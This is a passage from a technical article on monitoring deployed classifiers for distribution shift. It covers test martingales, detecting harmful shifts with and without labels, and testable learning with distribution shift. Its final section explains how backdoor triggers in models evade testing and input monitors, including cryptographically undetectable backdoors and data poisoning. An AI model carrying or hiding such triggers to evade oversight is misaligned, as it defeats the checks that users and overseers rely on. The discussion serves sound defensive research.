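With ε = −1, the gambler bets that examples will be strange, so p = 0.02 multiplies the balance by 1.48 and p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The multiplier averages 1 over all values of p, as a fair bet requires. It never exceeds 1.5, so the balance needs at least 12 examples to reach 100.

A long quiet period makes such a gambler slow to react. If 10 of the first 100 photographs are blurred, as expected, the balance of a gambler who bets on blur falls to about 10⁻¹⁶. If half the photographs are blurred from then on, this gambler needs about 80 more photographs to raise an alarm, whereas one starting fresh would need about ten. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Prinster and colleagues also use, in effect starts a new gambler at every step and adds up the balances. Its guarantee is weaker because it only limits how soon a false alarm comes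 on average. If the alarm is raised when the total reaches c, the average time until a false alarm is at least c steps, but a monitor that runs long enough will probably raise one.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Many changes in the inputs do no harm. If the second hospital bought a better camera and only one photograph in a hundred were blurred, the mix of blurred and sharp photographs would differ from the training data, but the error rate would fall. An alarm would then interrupt the classifier needlessly.

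Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the error rate itself. Their method needs the correct answers for at least some inputs, though these may arrive late, as biopsy results do. It raises an alarm when

```
lower bound on the current error rate
    > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance
```

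The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds for covariate shift, concept shift and any mixture of them, provided the examples are independent and the loss from a single error has an upper limit.

In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 held-out examples gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for the original error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. With the same figures, a classifier that erred on 7.5% of held-out photographs would have an upper bound of 10% on that rate, and the monitor would raise an alarm only once the lower bound on the current rate exceeded 15%. At the second hospital, where the rate is 17.5%, it would take about 600 photographs with known diagnoses to raise the lower bound above 15% if the bound were valid for only one sample size, and more if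 it were valid at all times.

If the distribution may keep drifting, the guarantee concerns the average error rate since monitoring began, which earlier low error rates can keep down after the current rate rises. Suppose the classifier processes 10,000 photographs at an error rate of 7.5% before the rate jumps to 17.5%. The average passes 15% only after another 30,000 photographs. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a separate test at every step. Like the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, it guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms instead of limiting the probability of ever raising one.

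Their experiments show why it is worth measuring harm directly. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested for a 10-point rise in errors after blurring the digits, drawing zigzags over them or moving them to a different position. Only moving them was consistently harmful, although that change would perhaps bother a human reader least. Another experiment used photographs with three densities of fog, and only the densest consistently made the model's sets of candidate answers omit the correct one too often.

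Prinster and colleagues try to adapt to harmless changes. Their method runs a second test martingale that reads only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main martingale begins to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current inputs, using weights that a further learned model estimates. If the relation between inputs and correct answers is unchanged and the weights are right, p is again evenly distributed and the main balance does not grow. Combining the two martingales gives a diagnosis:

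| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | no alarm | mild covariate shift, and the weights compensate for it |
| alarm | alarm | covariate shift too severe for the weights |
| no alarm | alarm | concept shift |

The diagnosis of concept shift relies on the first martingale's silence. A change in the inputs that it has missed could look the same.

On a dataset of medical expenses with a harmless change after 500 examples, the standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. On photographs with artificially altered brightness, the standard martingale raised an alarm even at the mildest level, when more than half the images were still clean. The weighted one did so only at the highest level, with 30% clean images. When Prinster and colleagues changed the correct answers instead, their method needed far fewer examples than Podkopaev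 and Ramdas's test, with a 1% limit on false alarms for both:

| Average delay, in examples | *WATCH* | Test of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The two methods test slightly different things. The martingale can also bet on large values of p, so it may raise an alarm because the model's errors have become unusually small, whereas a test for a rising error rate does not respond to such an improvement.

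The limit on false alarms also depends on assumptions. If the estimated weights are wrong, the weighted martingale may raise an alarm even though the model works well. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their theorem. The first versions claimed that successive p-values are always independent, but there is a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem requires that each new example not depend on the order of the earlier values, though it may depend on the values themselves. Their covariate-shift setting meets this condition, so the correction does not affect the experimental results.

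### Looking for harm without the correct answers

The main martingale in *WATCH* and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test both need correct answers, which may take months in medicine or lending. Without those answers, a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, like the one at the second hospital, is undetectable because every statistic computed from the inputs keeps its old distribution. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in experiments where a pure concept shift left every monitored quantity unchanged. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) summarises several proofs that nobody can predict a model's decline with certainty from unlabelled data, but notes that monitoring becomes feasible if one assumes a specific type of shift.

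In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors. The predictions can be poor as long as they tend to rank large errors above small ones. The method uses labelled data to choose a threshold for the predicted error, so that at most 20% of the inputs above it actually have small errors. In operation, it tracks the share of inputs above the threshold and raises an alarm when that share has clearly grown.

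Amoukou and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, assuming that the share of inputs the second model wrongly flags is no higher in operation than it was in calibration. If the new camera gives every photograph a slight tint that makes the second model flag more of them but doesn't cause the first model to make more errors, the assumption fails and the monitor raises a false alarm. Checking the assumption requires knowing the correct answers. They do not claim that it always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic cases.

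They tested the method on US census data, predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data and then applied it to the other states and later years. Only about 2% of the alarms were false. But the method detected just 48% of the harmful changes, on average about 430 examples after the change began.

That 48% is the test's *power*, the probability that it raises an alarm when there is a harmful change. If half of all deployments suffered a harmful change and the test behaved as it did on the census data, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability of a harmful change only from 50% to about 34%, even though the test rarely raises false alarms.

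Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models instead. Their method learns a whole distribution of possible last layers for the network, all of which fit the training data reasonably well. For each batch of new inputs, it draws many of these variants and records how often the most deviant one disagrees with the main model. It raises an alarm if this is higher than in 90% of batches from the training distribution, so about one batch in ten causes a false alarm when nothing has changed. The table gives the share of harmful changes that the method detected:

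| Batch size | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs, collected anew | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph-node slides, other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

A batch of 50 without an alarm is strong evidence against a change of this kind for the slides, but not for the heart data, where the detection rate also varied widely between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the correct answers. Someone who cannot check these assumptions can rely only on the measured figures, which apply to changes like those in the experiments.

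Even a few correct answers can help detect harmful shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of correct answers with many supplied by a model, and still limits false alarms. For the skin-lesion classifier, the correct answers could come from sending a random sample of patients for a biopsy or a second opinion, including patients whose photographs look ordinary.

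### What silence is worth

Ville's inequality bounds the probability of an alarm only when nothing has changed, so even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it for every α. To infer anything from the absence of an alarm, one has to know the test's power against a stated change.

When the gambler bets that half the photographs are blurred, and half really have been blurred since monitoring began, the balance reaches 100 within 30 photographs with a probability of about 98%. Thirty photographs without an alarm therefore rule out this change with about 98% confidence. But if the share of blurred photographs has only doubled to 20%, which raises the classifier's error rate from 7.5% to 10%, the balance tends to shrink, because one blurred and four sharp photographs multiply it by about 0.48. The probability of ever raising an alarm is then at most 21%, so even years without one would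 be weak evidence against this change.

A gambler who bets on a share of 20% uses the multipliers 2 and 0.89 and needs about 100 photographs to detect that share. Splitting the starting money equally between both bets lets the monitor detect either change, but it raises the number of photographs to about 120 because one half now has to grow by a factor of 200. The combined balance is still a fair bet, so the limit on false alarms stays at 1%, the same as for the other two designs, although the three differ greatly in power.

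*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) compares monitors that check whether a probabilistic model still describes a system. Their false-alarm rates stayed below the chosen limit α in all 148 test cases where the model was still valid. When the model was wrong, one way of constructing the monitors' bets raised the alarm earlier than another in 77% of the recorded runs and later in 5%, but the slower method detected the problem in more runs overall.

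Small changes also take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for one method, the expected delay is longer when the increase in the model's average loss is smaller. A useful statement of a test's power therefore includes the size of the change, the number of examples and the probability of detection, such as "the test has a 95% probability of detecting a 5-point rise in the error rate within 1,000 photographs".

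In one simple case, the power is easy to calculate. A monitor stores the range of brightness, contrast and sharpness in the training photographs and checks whether each new photograph lies within it. It has checked 3,000 photographs and found none outside. If a fraction r of photographs were outside, and each were an independent draw, the probability of finding none would be

```
(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰
```

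For r = 0.1% this is just under 5%, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of photographs fall outside the range. The absence of alarms supports this limit because the check recognises every photograph outside the range. If it recognised only half of them, the limit would be 0.2%.

The limit depends just as much on the photographs being independent. If the 3,000 photographs show only 100 patients, and all 30 photographs of a patient tend to be inside the range or outside it together, they provide little more evidence than 100 independent draws, and the limit rises to about 3%. The limit also applies only to conditions like those during the check. Taking an image of the tank every two seconds gives 3,000 images in 100 minutes, but if all were taken by day, they provide no evidence about the night.

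Even if the photographs are independent, the certificate covers only how often inputs fall outside the range. All 3,000 photographs may lie inside it when half are blurred, and the classifier would then misclassify about 525 of the 3,000. If the pathologists have also changed their criteria, the number of errors changes again without affecting the monitor's readings. Bounding the errors inside the range requires a further assumption about how the correct answers depend on the inputs. TDS learning (testable learning with distribution shift) starts from such an assumption.

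## Certifying a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled inputs

TDS learning assumes that the correct answers follow one rule from a known class, such as "melanoma if the score exceeds some threshold", and that the same rule holds in training and in deployment. Under this assumption, inputs without correct answers can be enough to bound a classifier's error. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced the framework. A learner receives training examples with correct answers and a batch of deployment inputs without them. It either rejects the batch, or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions:

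- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier errs on at most a share ε of deployment inputs.
- Completeness: if the deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The framework assumes nothing about how the deployment inputs are distributed, so it is the closest thing in learning theory to a sound assumption monitor. "Accept" corresponds to "satisfied" and "reject" to an alarm. Soundness has its usual meaning, except that it may fail with probability at most δ. This δ bounds the joint probability that the learner accepts and outputs a classifier with error above ε. Like the conformal bound for whole runs, it does not bound the share of accepted batches that get such a classifier.

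Completeness in TDS learning is narrower than in the general definition. The learner must accept when the inputs have not changed, but it may reject a harmless change. Test martingales similarly limit false alarms, but the absence of an alarm is informative only if we know the test's power. In TDS learning, soundness itself guarantees power against every harmful change in the inputs.

### Counting the inputs on which plausible classifiers disagree

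Suppose the skin-lesion classifier reduces each photograph to a score between 0 and 1 for the irregularity of the lesion's border, and answers "melanoma" when the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that some threshold always gives the correct diagnosis, though real dermatology is much more complicated. The training scores are spread evenly. The highest benign score is 0.49 and the lowest melanoma score is 0.51, so the correct threshold lies between them. The developers choose 0.50.

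For a score of 0.3 or 0.8, every threshold that fits the training data gives the same answer. The correct threshold is one of them, so the answer is right. The classifier can err only on scores between 0.49 and 0.51, which form the *disagreement region*.

The second hospital now supplies 10,000 photographs without diagnoses, and 200 of them fall in this region. The classifier therefore errs on at most 2% of the batch. If the photographs are independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share in the batch can fall below the share in the underlying distribution. At 95% confidence, the slack is

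```
√( ln(1/0.05) / (2 · 10,000) ) ≈ 0.012
```

The error rate on future photographs from the same distribution is then at most about 3.2%. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious for small shares. An exact binomial calculation gives about 2.3%.)

A learner with ε = 5% could accept a batch with up to 377 photographs in the region. If the inputs have not changed, about 200 should fall there, so a false alarm is extremely unlikely. If 1,500 photographs fall in the region, the learner rejects the batch, even though the classifier might label all of them correctly. If every lesion at the second hospital scores above 0.8, none falls in the region and the learner accepts the batch, even though the inputs have changed drastically.

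The contraction-safe controller for the tank uses similar reasoning. The correct threshold is a hidden state, and the training data confine it to an interval, as the sensor bound confines the water level. The learner accepts only if, for nearly all inputs, every threshold in the interval gives the same answer.

With many features, the counterpart of a threshold is a *halfspace*, a classifier that adds up weighted features and answers according to whether the total exceeds some value. Its boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. For halfspaces and other classes, Klivans and colleagues describe this procedure:

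1. Train a classifier so accurately that it disagrees with the correct one on at most a tiny share ε′ of the training distribution.
2. Define the disagreement region as all inputs on which two classifiers, each within ε′ of the trained one, give different answers.
3. Reject if more than ε/2 of the deployment inputs lie in the region. Otherwise output the trained classifier.

The other ε/2 covers sampling error. Completeness also requires the region to be small under the training distribution. It is small for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin if the inputs are Gaussian, with each feature an independent standard normal variable. Suppose there are two features and the training data fix the boundary's angle to within one degree. The region is then two opposite wedges, each two degrees wide, which together contain 4/360, or about 1.1%, of the training distribution.

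The method fails when the boundary is far from the origin. With 100 features and a boundary at distance 10, a Gaussian input lies beyond the boundary with probability below 10⁻²³. All training examples then have the same label, so they give no information about the boundary's direction. Halfspaces facing in every direction fit the data, and some of them disagree on every input at distance 10 or more. Nearly half of the training distribution is that far out, so the learner would reject even if nothing had changed.

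### Comparing moments

For a distant boundary, the learner can give every input the answer shared by all the training examples. It then only needs to check that few deployment inputs lie beyond the boundary, whatever its direction. It can do this using *moments*, which are averages of products of features. A moment's degree is the number of factors in the product, so the average of one feature has degree 1, and the average of a feature's square or of a product of two features has degree 2.

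In a standard normal distribution, the averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ are 1, 3 and 15. If the deployment inputs have the same averages along some direction, each of them limits the share of inputs more than 5 units out:

- The second moment allows at most 1/5² = 4%.
- The fourth allows at most 3/5⁴ = 0.48%.
- The sixth allows at most 15/5⁶ = 0.1%.

For general halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues combine both methods. If the training data contain enough examples of each answer, the learner counts inputs in the disagreement region. Otherwise, it gives every input the same answer and compares moments up to a degree proportional to log(1/ε).

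Comparing moments also works for more complicated classes. The learner compares the moments of the deployment inputs with those of the training distribution and rejects if any moment differs noticeably. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p to the training answers, coded as +1 and −1, and outputs the sign of p.

The proof relies on the fact that the square of a polynomial is a polynomial. If the difference between two polynomials is a + bx, the average of its square is

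```
a² + 2ab · (average of x) + b² · (average of x²)
```

If the moments match, this average is the same in training and deployment, whatever else has changed. But the correct classifier f jumps between −1 and +1, so it is not a polynomial. The proof therefore needs two *sandwiching polynomials*, one on or below f at every possible input and one on or above it, with a small average squared gap in training. The learner does not have to find them, as long as they exist. The argument then runs as follows:

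1. On the training inputs, p is close to f and therefore to the lower polynomial.
2. The moments match, so p is also close to the lower polynomial on the deployment inputs.
3. For the same reason, the gap between the sandwiching polynomials stays small in deployment.
4. Since f lies between them at every input, p is close to f in deployment too.
5. Wherever the sign of p is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1. The error rate is therefore at most the average squared difference.

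The sandwich must hold at every possible input because the deployment inputs may come from anywhere. The amount of computation rises quickly with the degree. For 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4.

### When the correct answers change

Suppose the pathologists at the second hospital use stricter criteria for melanoma, so the correct threshold there is 0.7 instead of the first hospital's 0.5. The scores are still spread evenly, so about 200 of 10,000 again lie between 0.49 and 0.51, and the learner accepts. But the classifier now misclassifies every photograph scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, which is 20% of them.

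This is concept shift, and it violates the assumption that one threshold is right at both hospitals. The quantity λ measures the violation as the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any one classifier in the class achieves. A threshold t between 0.5 and 0.7 misclassifies a fraction t − 0.5 of the training distribution and 0.7 − t of the deployment distribution. These errors add to 0.2, and thresholds outside this range do worse, so λ is 0.2.

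An older result explains why λ appears in the guarantee. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives it in this form:

```
deployment error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy
```

The *discrepancy* is the largest increase, from training to deployment, in how often any classifier in the class disagrees with the trained one. To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. The trained classifier errs in deployment only where f* errs or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment is at most their rate in training plus the discrepancy. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them errs. Adding up these rates gives the bound.

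In the example, the training error and the discrepancy are both zero, so the bound is 20%, which equals the true error. The learner can estimate the training error and the discrepancy from the data it has, but, as Stavropoulos notes, it generally cannot estimate λ without correct answers from deployment.

Klivans and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this. They consider two deployments with the same inputs as the training data. The correct answers are also the same in the first deployment, but all of them are reversed in the second. The learner receives identical data in both cases. Completeness requires it to accept in the first, so it accepts equally often in the second. In the first case λ is 0, so its classifier must be right on nearly all inputs. The same classifier is then wrong on nearly all inputs in the second case, where λ is 1 because any classifier errs on each input either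 in training or in deployment. A guarantee of error much below λ would therefore be false.

These two deployments are indistinguishable, just as the intact tank and the leaking tank with a stuck sensor are. Klivans and colleagues call their example contrived because no learner could do anything useful when every answer flips, but the reasoning also applies to small changes. In the earlier example, where the second hospital's pathologists diagnosed four lesions in a hundred differently, λ was 4% for any class that contains the first hospital's rule. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already studied what such learning must assume about how the two distributions are related.

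A few biopsy results from deployment are far more informative about the classifier's accuracy than any number of unlabelled photographs. If the classifier errs on 20% of lesions, biopsies of 20 randomly chosen lesions would all agree with it only about 1% of the time. If it errs on 4%, 74 such biopsies would reveal at least one error with 95% probability.

Without such answers, the best possible guarantee is about λ + ε. Klivans and colleagues guarantee O(λ) + ε, which multiplies λ by a constant. With the moment method the constant is 32, so the guarantee is informative only if λ is below about 3%. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) reduces the constant to nearly 1, but its bound also includes the lowest training error of any classifier in the class.

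Stavropoulos removes this extra term by training for a different goal. For every classifier f in the class, the trained classifier h must satisfy

```
share of deployment inputs on which h and f disagree ≤ training error of f + ε
```

This condition does not depend on the correct answers for the deployment inputs. Applied to f*, it implies that h errs on at most λ + ε of those inputs, because h is wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree. If nothing has changed and the best classifier errs 5% of the time, λ is 10%. Ignoring ε, the older guarantee then limits the error rate to 15% and the new one to 10%. A held-out sample would give an error rate of about 5%, but it supports that figure for deployment only if we assume that neither the inputs nor the answers have changed.

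Developers can sometimes lower λ by allowing more rules. Suppose the training scores cover only the range from 0 to 0.6, the deployment scores lie between 0.6 and 1, and the correct rule is "melanoma between 0.5 and 0.9". If the class contains only thresholds, a threshold of 0.5 fits all the training data but is wrong on the quarter of deployment scores above 0.9, so λ is 25%. The learner still accepts, because no deployment score is near 0.5. If the class contains all intervals, λ is zero, but the training data do not determine where the interval ends. Plausible intervals therefore disagree on nearly every deployment input, and the learner rejects. Allowing intervals replaces an undetected error with a rejection, but the learner would also reject if "melanoma" were correct for every score from 0.5 to 1.

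### What the theorems cover

The first paper on TDS learning gives algorithms for the classes below, where d is the number of features. "Uniform" means yes/no features with all combinations equally likely. The last column gives the exponent of d in the running time, leaving out constants and smaller factors:

| Classifiers | Training inputs | Does the guarantee allow λ > 0? | Exponent of d |
|---|---|---|---|
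| Halfspaces with the boundary through the origin | log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | yes | constant |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | no | log(1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | yes | 1/ε² |
| Regions bounded by ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | yes | ℓ⁶/ε² |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform | yes | log(s/ε) |
| Logical formulas of size s and depth ℓ | uniform | yes | √s · log(s/ε)^(5ℓ/2) |

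These algorithms count as efficient because their running time grows polynomially with d when ε and the classifier size are fixed. For ε = 0.1, however, 1/ε² is 100, and with d = 100 features, d^(1/ε²) is 100^100, which is far more steps than any computer could run. Allowing λ > 0 for halfspaces therefore takes a great deal of computation.

Klivans and colleagues prove that no efficient TDS learning algorithm exists for some natural classes. Two examples are monotone functions, where changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can never change the answer from "melanoma" to "benign", and convex sets, which generalise intervals to many dimensions. With uniform inputs for monotone functions and Gaussian inputs for convex sets, any TDS learner with an error of at most 10% needs at least 2^(0.04d) training examples or as many deployment inputs, once the number of features d is large enough. For 1,000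 features, that formula gives about a trillion. The bound holds even if λ is zero. Ordinary learning of both classes is much easier, with an exponent that grows roughly like √d instead of d. Part of the difficulty is that deployment inputs drawn from a small hidden collection look like inputs from the full distribution until some of them repeat.

In *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) prove that no statistical-query algorithm can handle even a single general halfspace in polynomial time unless both answers are reasonably common in training. Statistical-query algorithms use the data only through estimated averages, and include most common methods. For his stricter criterion, Stavropoulos derives a running-time lower bound with an exponent of order 1/ε for halfspaces, so the 1/ε² in the table might be improvable.

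Stavropoulos also describes how the number of examples needed for TDS learning depends on a class's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the best classifier in the class can match random coin flips on a sample. If it takes m inputs to make this match poor, then roughly m examples suffice for TDS learning, and at least about √m are necessary. A class that can fit coin flips on a million inputs therefore needs at least about a thousand examples.

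Being able to reject matters for the positive results. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that without further restrictions the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. They also identify settings where unlabelled deployment inputs provably help and can make up most of the large sample.

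### Accepting harmless changes

Moment comparisons can be far too sensitive. Suppose a feature has an average square of 1 in training, and a software fault sets it to 1,000 in one deployment input out of a million. This adds 1,000²/1,000,000 = 1 to the average square, doubling it. The learner rejects, although the fault can affect only one answer in a million.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) solves this by removing outliers. Its procedure repeatedly searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger in deployment than in training, finds a cut-off above which deployment inputs are far more common than training inputs, and removes the inputs above it. In the example, it would remove the inputs with the value 1,000. The learner then accepts any deployment distribution within a total-variation distance of order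 ε from the training distribution. Such a shift adds only an error of order ε, even if the classifier is wrong on every changed input.

Some harmless changes are much larger. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' 2024 paper describes learners that accept a wide range of deployment distributions, including some with several separate clusters or many extreme values. For regions bounded by halfspaces, the learner can locate the correct boundary approximately from the training data, so the test only has to check that not too many deployment inputs lie close to the learned boundary, which takes polynomial time. Training and testing are separate, so a developer could train the classifier and a hospital could run the test on its own photographs.

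The paper on intersections of halfspaces uses a finite version of the disagreement region. Its learner lists candidate classifiers that all fit the training data well, at least one of which is close to the correct classifier. It then measures how often each pair disagrees on the deployment inputs. If every pair agrees on nearly all of these inputs, the learner can safely output any candidate.

### Abstaining on single inputs

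A classifier can decline to answer individual inputs instead of rejecting a whole batch. In the threshold example, it could refer every photograph with a score between 0.49 and 0.51 to a doctor. If 1,500 of 10,000 photographs score in this range, it still answers the other 8,500, all correctly as long as the threshold has not moved. This is the idea of *PQ learning*, where P and Q stand for the training and deployment distributions. A PQ learner must give wrong answers to at most a share ε of deployment inputs and decline at most a share ε of training inputs. Goel and colleagues note that the share of deployment inputs it declines is then at most ε plus the total-variation distance between P and Q.

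Noise in the training answers makes this harder. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, split λ into the training error and the deployment error of the classifier that achieves it. If the learner may decline a share η of training inputs, their guarantee is

```
wrong answers ≤ deployment part of λ
                + (training part of λ + lowest training error) / η + ε
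```

Suppose the best classifier is right on all deployment inputs but wrong on 1% of training inputs. With η = 10%, the guarantee is (1% + 1%)/10% = 20%, plus ε. The sum must be divided by η because the errors may all lie in a small part of the training distribution that many deployment inputs come from.

Their algorithm removes deployment inputs until no remaining kind of input is much more common than in training. It does not require the moments to match, which would often be impossible. For example, if the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the deployment inputs from 0 to 1, the learner can match the averages only by declining a large share of valid inputs. But no deployment input is more than twice as common as in training, so the error rate can at most double. The method learns logical rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" much faster than earlier PQ learners, and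 it extends to rules built from a fixed number of halfspaces under any log-concave training distribution.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for accepting or rejecting whole batches yields an efficient algorithm for abstaining on single inputs, and vice versa. When a TDS learner rejects a batch, it has found some difference between the training and deployment inputs. Their construction uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions and runs the learner again in each. It answers where the learner accepts and abstains where nearly all inputs come from deployment. Regions with almost only training inputs hardly matter, since few deployment inputs fall there.

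PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as a problem about logical rules that the paper describes as a long-standing barrier in learning theory, and the equivalence means that the same is true of TDS learning. Efficient algorithms for halfspaces therefore probably need an assumption about the training inputs, such as the Gaussian distribution in the table. Klivans and Patel's team found that a learner can avoid this assumption, and learn halfspaces efficiently from any training distribution, if it can ask for the correct answers to inputs of its own choice before deployment. This would be practical with a simulator but not in pathology, because a pathologist can't biopsy a lesion that the learner has made up.

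### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to tasks where the correct answer is a number that a small neural network can approximate. The guaranteed error bound is again the lowest training error in the class plus λ plus ε, now measured as root-mean-square errors. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and a technical condition limits how unevenly polynomials can behave on them. For deeper networks with more general units, the time can grow exponentially with 1/ε and the size of the first layer.

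This version also requires very large correct answers to be rare enough in deployment. If the correct answer is a million for one input in a million, and the model predicts zero there, that error alone produces a root-mean-square error of 1,000. The authors prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Their algorithm fits a polynomial model to the data instead of training a network by gradient descent, so the certificate applies to the polynomial model.

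For classification, developers can test a network they have already trained. The discrepancy test that Stavropoulos uses works for any classifier it can query, even one outside the class in the theorem. But λ still depends on that class. If the class consists of halfspaces and the best of them errs on 20% of training examples, λ is at least 20%. The bound on the network's deployment error is then also at least 20%, even if the network makes no errors.

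## Why the guarantee does not carry over to learned models in general

TDS learning bounds a classifier's error only if the correct answers follow one rule from a class specified in advance. Nobody can specify a useful class for a language model that drafts contracts, answers medical questions and writes software. Its developers have its training text and can record its inputs and outputs, but they have no equations for where the inputs come from or what the outputs will cause.

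The water tank's certificate depends on five premises. The table compares them with what a learned model usually has when nobody has written down a model of its world:

| Premise | Water tank | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| A law for which observations are possible | x' = f, with limits on f | a record of inputs that occurred |
| A proof that every step that fits the law is safe | J holds after each such step | an error rate, averaged over inputs |
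| A bound on what is hidden | the level is within Δ of the reading | no bound on the correct answer |
| Steps that connect | J after one step is the premise of the next | outputs can change later inputs |
| A verified fallback | drain the tank | often none |

Mitsch and Platzer write that without a model, tests and proofs establish nothing beyond the concrete cases tried. This is slightly too strong, because a random sample also supports statements about the distribution it came from, though these are much weaker than the tank's certificate.

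### Possible inputs and recorded inputs

The tank's equation applies to levels that have never been recorded. Suppose every recorded level is between 3 and 7. If the level is now 8 and a flow of 0.4 runs for two seconds, the equation predicts 8.8, and the model monitor accepts that reading even though both levels are outside the recorded range. If the level jumps from 4 to 6 at zero flow, the monitor raises an alarm even though both levels are within it. A monitor that checked only the recorded range would wrongly reject the first change and accept the second.

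A monitor that learns from pairs of readings could catch the jump. But accepting the step from 8 to 8.8 requires assuming that the pattern it learned between 3 and 7 continues above 7. That assumption is a transition law, even if nobody has written it down, and the records contain no evidence for it.

Developers can estimate how often unrecorded cases will turn up. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 200 kinds of lesion that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next photograph shows a kind missing from the collection is 200/10,000, or 2%. This estimate applies only if the distribution stays the same, and developers still don't know what the missing kinds look like or how the classifier will label them.

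### Accuracy on average and on every input

Even a monitor that could establish a perfect match with the training distribution would certify a different kind of statement from the tank's:

```
tank:           for every step that fits the model, J holds afterwards
learned model:  averaged over all inputs, at most a share ε of the answers is wrong
```

With ε = 3% and a decision every two seconds, a controller would issue a wrong command about once every 67 seconds.

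Average accuracy also does not show how errors are distributed across tasks, which affects how many tasks a model completes. Suppose three models each give correct answers 97% of the time, and each task needs ten correct answers in a row. A model whose errors are independent completes 74% of tasks. One whose errors all fall in the same 3% of tasks completes 97%, and one that never makes two errors in the same task completes 70%.

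*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently current models answer questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all the variants correctly on every try, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. In every group, each of the five succeeded at least once in four tries, so they usually had the ability but did not apply it reliably.

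The percentages show that a model can fail on a simple question close to one it answers correctly. They don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions built from ones that some model had already got wrong. A monitor that flags difficult or unusual inputs would probably miss these failures on simple questions. It could flag images more readily, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that would only lower the average error.

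### Rare triggers

An average error rate is least informative about errors that are rare by design. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger in the input. If one random input in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires about three million inputs. But whoever planted the backdoor can include the trigger in every input they send.

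Better inspection may not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that nobody can detect in practice. One construction uses a digital signature scheme, so finding a trigger by testing the model is about as hard as forging a signature without the secret key. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data could still flag a trigger that makes an input look strange, but an attacker has a strong incentive to choose one that doesn't.

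The result concerns a trainer who controls the learning process. Other attackers can only add bad examples to the training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) claims that backdoors planted this way lack the cryptographic protection. If so, backdoors planted by outsiders may still be detectable.

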